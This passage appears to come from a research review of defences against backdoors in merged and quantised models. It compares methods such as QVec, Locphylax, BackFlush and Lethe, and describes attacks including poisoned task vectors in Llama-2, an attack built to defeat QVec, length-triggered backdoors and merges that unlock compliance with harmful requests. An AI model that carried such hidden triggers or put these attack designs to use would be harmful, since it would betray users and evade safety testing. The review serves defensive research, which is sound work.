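On CIFAR10, QVec reduced the ASR of an 8-bit attack on a small convolutional network from 98.24% to 0.14%, while accuracy fell from 90.23% to 88.83%. Rounding to 4 bits was harder. In one test on Tiny-ImageNet (small images in 200 classes), no coefficient kept 98% of the accuracy, so the method fell back to α = 0 and left the backdoor in place. Relaxing the limit to 95% gave an ASR of 10.03%, compared with 2.32% and 1.58% for two older defences that adjust the quantisation itself. QVec also worked on language models in which quantisation alone triggers the behaviour. After 8-bit quantisation,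 a version of Gemma-2B inserted the attacker's keyword into 92.9% of its answers, and QVec cut this to 0.07%.

α is chosen as the value with the lowest ASR among those that preserve accuracy. Measuring ASR requires examples of the attack, but the paper assumes elsewhere that the defender has none. Results for a real defender could therefore be somewhat worse.

Yang, Tsai and Yu ran a kind of control that the tests of IBVS lack. They shuffled the entries of δ within each layer, which keeps the vector's size but destroys its direction. The shuffled vector worked best at a coefficient of about 0.8, and the real one at 0.2 to 0.4. Direction clearly matters, but a large enough random change also had some effect. Plain random noise cut the success rate of another 8-bit attack on CIFAR10 from 97.49% to 6.77% with almost no loss of accuracy, so some of these backdoors are fragile.

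They also designed an attack against QVec. The attack plants a few huge weights in each layer to widen the gaps between the allowed values. On CIFAR10, QVec at 8 bits reduced the attack's ASR from 91.87% to 7.96%. The huge weights also reduced the model's accuracy from 90.23% to 61.23%, which would put off most users.

QVec does not remove backdoors that are active at full precision. A merged model that contains BadMerging already misbehaves before quantisation, so there is no reason to expect the backdoor to appear in δ. QVec works because its vector comes from the attacker's own model, unlike a vector made from a white square.

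### Comparing what the methods need

The rows below come from tests with different attacks, models and tasks, so a lower ASR in one row does not mean its method is better.

| Method | What the defender needs | Change to the weights | ASR | Accuracy cost | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TBAR with DECREE | Clean images and a clean encoder for comparison | Subtracts a vector made with a reconstructed trigger | BadNets 99.93% to 15.28%, Blend 99.94% to 1.20% (ViT-L/14) | 0.6 and 1.1 points | DECREE does not detect BadCLIP |
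| LFPM | The pre-trained model and 10,000 labelled images | Mixes in an anti-backdoor model | BadMerging 98.42% to 0.49% | 5.0 points on average | Large losses on satellite images and traffic signs |
| Dilution | Several other models for the same task | Averages them with the suspect model | Rare-word trigger 100% to 12.7% | None | BadMerging |
| DAM | The separate models and unlabelled images | Resets masked weights to their pre-trained values | 70.83% to 64.47% on two attacked tasks | 0.7 points | Most of the backdoor on satellite images survives |
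| QVec | The full-precision model and validation images | Subtracts the difference made by quantisation | 98.24% to 0.14% (8-bit, CIFAR10) | 1.4 points | Backdoors active at full precision |

For a merge of different tasks with an unknown backdoor, LFPM has by far the best results, though its designers ran the tests. Dilution is not an option there, because each skill usually comes from a single model. For several models of the same task, the defender can average them first, which takes no extra work, and then run DECREE on the result to look for any backdoor that survived.

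Several of these methods need a clean model for comparison. DECREE's size test and the search for SIG's target class both require one, and LFPM uses the pre-trained model as its clean reference. People who merge models always have the pre-trained weights, which gives them an advantage over someone who downloads a single finished model. The advantage disappears if the attacker poisoned the pre-trained model itself, because both models in every comparison would then contain the backdoor.

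## Language models and attacks without a fixed trigger

Nearly all the tests of defensive vectors used image classifiers, which pick one label from a fixed list, whereas a language model writes free text. The attacker may want a wrong label, a fixed sentence or compliance with harmful requests, and the trigger may be a topic or a writing style instead of a particular word. These differences make it harder to build a matching vector and to tell whether subtracting it has worked.

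### A poisoned task vector in Llama-2

Hsu and colleagues tested BadTV on the chat version of Llama-2. BadTV uses a single vector that installs one backdoor when added to a model and another when subtracted. They gave the model a clean task vector for following instructions, then added or subtracted a poisoned one. The triggers were the words "quixotic" and "pulchritudinous", and the attacker wanted the model to classify any sentence containing them as negative.

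| Poisoned dataset | ASR, vector added | CA, vector added | ASR, vector subtracted | CA, vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 83.4% | 90.1% | 90.5% | 52.5% |
| Emotion | 80.7% | 88.4% | 85.1% | 24.7% |
| Twitter | 79.8% | 85.2% | 84.8% | 35.3% |
| hh-rlhf | 82.4% | 89.1% | 89.0% | 48.5% |

The attack works on a language model, though its ASR was lower than on CLIP, where it was often close to 100%. A user would struggle to notice the backdoor, because the model's average score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, was 34% with it and 35% without it.

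The ASR figures may overstate the attack's success. Hsu and colleagues define ASR as the share of all test examples that the model assigns to the target class, including examples that actually belong to that class. About half the film reviews in SST-2 are negative, so a model with no backdoor would score around 50% under this definition. The SST-2 result after subtraction also fits a model that labels nearly every review negative, with or without a trigger.

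Hsu and colleagues' experiment on Llama-2 is evidence that poisoned task vectors are a problem for language models. They did not test a defensive vector on Llama-2, so the experiment does not show whether subtraction can fix the problem.

### Subtracting activations instead of weights

In *Backdoor Attribution*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) also subtract a "backdoor vector", but they subtract it from the model's activations (the internal numbers it computes while processing a prompt) and leave the weights unchanged. According to *SafeSeek* (2026), which reviews the method, adding the vector while the model runs strengthens the backdoor, and subtracting the vector suppresses it. Yu and colleagues report that changing a single representation this way can reduce the ASR to about 0%.

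An independent replication tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-Chat. Its author fine-tuned both models on a mixture of ordinary and poisoned instructions, so that the trigger "Current Year: 2024" produced the fixed reply "I am sorry. I can not help with that". The author then built and used the vector in three steps:

1. For each attention head, replace its activation on a clean prompt with its average activation on triggered prompts, and measure how much more likely the fixed reply becomes.
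2. Take the heads with the largest effect and add up their average activations on triggered prompts.
3. Subtract this sum from the activations of one layer while the model answers.

The subtraction cut the ASR by 75% on Qwen and 95% on Llama-2, but this ASR counted only replies that contained the exact fixed sentence. At layer 20 of Llama-2, the best layer by this measure, the trigger still made the model refuse harmless questions in slightly different words. There, 69.5% of the replies were "Sorry. I can not help with that."

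The author therefore had another language model sort the replies into good, strange, wrong and refused. On a sample of 280 replies that the author also labelled by hand, the automatic judge was right 95.4% of the time and the author 96.1%. The replication then scored removal by how many good answers came back:

behavioural ASR = 1 − (share of good answers after removal) / (share of good answers expected from the baseline)

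| Model | Good answers after subtraction | Good answers expected | Behavioural ASR | Fall in behavioural ASR | Fall in ordinary ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 20.70% | 73.83% | 72.0% | 28% | 75% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 30.47% | 65.63% | 53.6% | 46% | 95% |

For Llama-2, even this comparison seems to overstate how well the method works. The 30.47% appears to come from layer 11, which gave the most good answers. A defender who chose the layer by ASR would have picked layer 20, which gave only about a tenth as many, and the resulting model would almost never have answered triggered questions properly.

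Switching off the responsible heads worked even less well. With 32 heads off, the ordinary ASR on Llama-2 was about 65%, and counting other refusals as well raised it to about 99%. Answers to prompts without the trigger also got worse.

The behavioural measure is also flawed because it treats a wrong answer and a refusal alike, so it cannot separate a surviving backdoor from damage caused by the subtraction, even though a defender would respond to the two differently. This backdoor is also an extreme case, since chat models can refuse in many ways and exact matching misses most of them. The criticism of ASR still matters for defensive vectors, because this vector came from the attacker's own trigger and should have been an easy case.

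ASR can also be misleading when the attacker's goal is compliance with harmful requests, because a defence could lower it by making the model refuse more requests of every kind. Iwahana and colleagues therefore also score how helpful the repaired model's ordinary answers are.

### Planting a known backdoor and training it away

Several groups have used known backdoors in language models against unknown ones, but by training instead of subtraction. The method in *Backdoor Collapse*, called Locphylax, assumes that the defender has some clean training data and knows neither the trigger nor the attacker's goal. It has two stages:

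1. Fine-tune the suspect model on clean examples and on examples with two known triggers. In one test the triggers were "Make life better" and a nonsense word, and both led to the reply "What can I say". The training objective also pulls the two planted backdoors together, as described earlier.
2. Fine-tune the model again on clean examples and on the same triggered examples, this time with the correct answers.

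The main test used models that classify film reviews, with backdoors triggered by a word, a phrase or a paragraph. The table gives the average ASR over the three trigger types.

| Defence | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.60% | 94.98% | 99.33% |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | 41.47% | 90.29% | 89.58% |
| Mixing in clean weights, then fine-tuning | 18.73% | 27.49% | 9.42% |
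| Locphylax | 5.88% | 2.92% | 4.42% |

The overall average for Locphylax is 4.41%, and clean accuracy rose slightly after the repair on all three models. Fine-tuning on clean data did far worse, so the planted backdoors seem to contribute a great deal.

This looks inconsistent with Iwahana and colleagues' finding that removing one backdoor often doesn't remove another with a different goal. They assume the defender knows the attacker's goal and can plant a backdoor that shares it. Locphylax may avoid the problem by overwriting the attacker's response with the defender's, so that both backdoors have the same goal when the second stage begins. The attackers' goals in its tests were often simple, such as starting the reply with "Aha", and more elaborate behaviour may be harder to overwrite.

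A test on Qwen2.5-7B supports the overwriting explanation. Before the defender planted any backdoors, disabling the selectivity of one attention head in the layers most important to the attacker's backdoor cut the original trigger's ASR by 40% on average. After planting, the same kind of intervention cut it by 94%. The critical layer had also moved from layer 18 to layer 4, where the defender's backdoors were, so planting had apparently rerouted the attacker's backdoor through them.

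Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026) object in *BackFlush* that Locphylax assumes, without validation in practice, that unlearning synthetic triggers also removes the original ones. The low ASRs above are some validation, though they come from Locphylax's designers. BackFlush teaches the suspect model auxiliary data and then makes it unlearn that data, while training continues on clean examples. Rachapudi and colleagues report an ASR of about 1% and clean accuracy of about 99%.

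They describe the auxiliary data as clean. If learning and unlearning harmless material is enough to remove a backdoor, the method may not depend on similarity between backdoors, and the disruption caused by training could be what removes it. Running Locphylax with harmless new facts in place of the planted triggers would test this.

BackFlush also includes a test for backdoors. The defender measures the loss on examples of a new backdoor, before any training on them, in both the suspect model and a clean one. A clearly lower loss in the suspect model suggests that it already contains a backdoor. People who merge models could use the pre-trained model as the clean one, but fine-tuning changes the loss even when it adds no backdoor, so they would need to set the detection threshold carefully.

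### Why this is different from subtracting a vector

Write θₛ for the suspect model's weights, p for the change made by planting a known backdoor, and r for the change made by the second stage of training. The repaired model is

θ′ = θₛ + p + r

If the second stage simply reversed the first, r would equal −p and the defender would get θₛ back, with the attacker's backdoor intact. The repair therefore works only if the two changes don't cancel. A defensive vector contains only the planting step, measured in another copy of the model, and subtracting it has no equivalent of r. Training adjusts the suspect model based on its own errors, using correct answers as targets. Subtraction moves every model in the same direction and uses no correct answers. That may be why training on a known backdoor has suppressed such different triggers in language models, while subtracting a white square's vector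 left so much of BadMerging's effect in place.

Locphylax requires the defender to train each merged model, whereas a vector can be reused. It also needs clean data, which people who merge strangers' models may not have for every task. Iwahana and colleagues' main experiments used only 200 examples to plant the known backdoor and 200 to remove it.

An intermediate experiment would help separate the effects of the two approaches. The defender could plant a known backdoor in the merged model itself, record p, and subtract h × p from the merged model as it was before planting. If this worked better than using a vector measured on a spare copy, it would matter which model the defender measures the vector on. If only retraining worked, the correct answers would be the more likely reason.

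### Backdoors triggered by topics, styles or length

*Lethe*, a USENIX Security 2026 paper by Chen, Sun and colleagues, compares its own defence with eight existing ones. The defence, also called Lethe, extends the idea of dilution. It trains a clean model on less than 10% of the user's training data and merges it with the suspect model. It also adds dictionary definitions of important words to each prompt, to draw the model's attention away from the trigger.

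The next table gives ASRs for GPT2-XL, an older language model with 1.5 billion weights. AutoPoison plants its backdoor through training data, and BadEdit does so by editing a few weights. CBA's backdoor activates only when several trigger words appear together, and DTBA's activates in response to a scenario spread over a conversation. The BadEdit and CBA results are for film reviews, and the AutoPoison and DTBA results are for chat.

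| Defence | AutoPoison | BadEdit | CBA | DTBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.0% | 98.4% | 100% | 65.0% |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | 5.5% | 1.5% | 100% | 22.0% |
| Pruning, then fine-tuning | 0.0% | 26.7% | 37.5% | 24.5% |
| Distillation (NAD) | 6.5% | 7.8% | 29.7% | 23.5% |
| BEEAR | 4.5% | 2.2% | 28.6% | 13.0% |
| Lethe | 3.0% | 0.0% | 3.6% | 9.5% |

Fine-tuning on clean data nearly eliminated BadEdit but had no effect on CBA. Results also depended on the dataset, as the same defence cut CBA's ASR from 74.9% to 22.6% in emotion recognition. A result for one attack on one dataset is therefore a poor guide to how a defence will perform elsewhere. Lethe was the most consistent defence, although DTBA still succeeded against it 16.0% of the time on a DeepSeek-R1 model.

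None of the eight existing defences in the comparison subtracts a vector made from a known trigger, so the comparison does not show how subtraction would rank. Its harder attacks indicate what such a vector would have to match. Chen, Sun and colleagues call attacks such as DTBA "triggerless", but a hidden condition still activates them, which can be a topic, a writing style or a sentence structure. A vector made from one strange word would contain changes for recognising that word, which are of little use against a backdoor activated by a topic. Only the changes that produce the attacker's chosen behaviour could still help.

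Some evidence suggests that those changes are enough, at least for retraining towards a shared goal. Of the three backdoors that Iwahana and colleagues suppressed with "BadMagic", one responded to a writing style and another to a sentence structure.

*MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a backdoor that depends on the length of the input. The paper estimates how much each word contributed to the model's prediction. With an ordinary backdoor, the contribution was concentrated on the trigger word, but with the length backdoor it was spread over the text around and after the length threshold. Searching for a suspicious word would therefore probably miss this backdoor. A defender could still plant their own length-based backdoor, but only if they thought of length as a possible trigger.

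### Harm that appears only after merging

Two results from 2026 are a more basic problem for defensive vectors, because in both the merged model is dangerous although its parts look safe. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two contributed models that each refuse most harmful requests. When merged, they comply with 71.9% to 85.4% of these requests, compared with 1.9% to 24.0% for merges of the unmodified models. The requests contain no trigger.

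Against attacks without a fixed trigger, a vector built from a known trigger would mostly contain the wrong changes, those that let the model recognise the defender's trigger and connect it to a response. If the defender had planted a backdoor for harmful compliance, the vector might also contain part of a general shift from refusing to complying, and subtracting that part could help. But the more cleanly the vector isolates the trigger, the less subtracting it affects requests without one. Ordinary negation would suit these attacks better. The defender would fine-tune a spare copy of the model to comply with harmful requests in general and subtract the resulting vector, much as Ilharco and colleagues did with toxic comments.

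Unlike a hidden backdoor, this problem shows up in an ordinary safety test of the merged model. The contributed models also show some signs of tampering before they are merged. The two modified Llama-2 models complied with 26.3% and 29.0% of harmful requests on their own, up from 3.1% and 8.1%, and the modified Mistral models lost more than 14 points on MMLU. Li and colleagues also tried a merging method designed to preserve safety, but it put nearly all the weight on one of the two models, which in effect abandons the merge.

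*Towards Merging-Conditional Backdoor Un-alignment Against Large Language Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor that still uses a trigger but needs only one malicious contributor. Before merging, the contributed model refuses every harmful request in their test, with or without the trigger. After merging, the trigger makes the merged model comply in 86% to 96% of cases, or 72% to 86% when a language model judges whether the reply is really harmful.

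This means that testing each contributed model with the trigger and leaving out the one that responds does not work. One detector scored between 50% and 57% on the contributed models and at least 94% on the merged models. A score of 50% is chance level, and 100% means the detector separates triggered from clean requests perfectly.

The merged model contains an active backdoor, so subtraction still has a target. A vector built for the same goal could include some of the changes that turn refusal into compliance, but not the interaction between the malicious model and the others, because the defender builds the vector without those models. The earlier description of a poisoned task vector as a benign change plus a separate backdoor change also does not apply, since the attacker's contribution does not produce the backdoor by itself.

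The defender would have to subtract after merging and then test again, because subtraction changes the weights, and a dormant backdoor can start working when the weights change. Chen, Chen and colleagues found that fine-tuning the dormant Qwen model on 200 safety examples raised its ASR from 0% to 95.83%. Rounding the weights of a dormant Llama model to 8 bits also made its backdoor work, although the model then complied with most harmful requests even without the trigger.

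Existing repairs gave mixed results. Applying the same fine-tuning to the merged model left an ASR of 25% or less under all three merging methods. Pruning left 25% or less under two of them but 81.67% under TIES. Averaging enough models diluted the backdoor, even though merging itself activates it. The ASR was 87.5% with three models, 16.67% with four and 0% with six.
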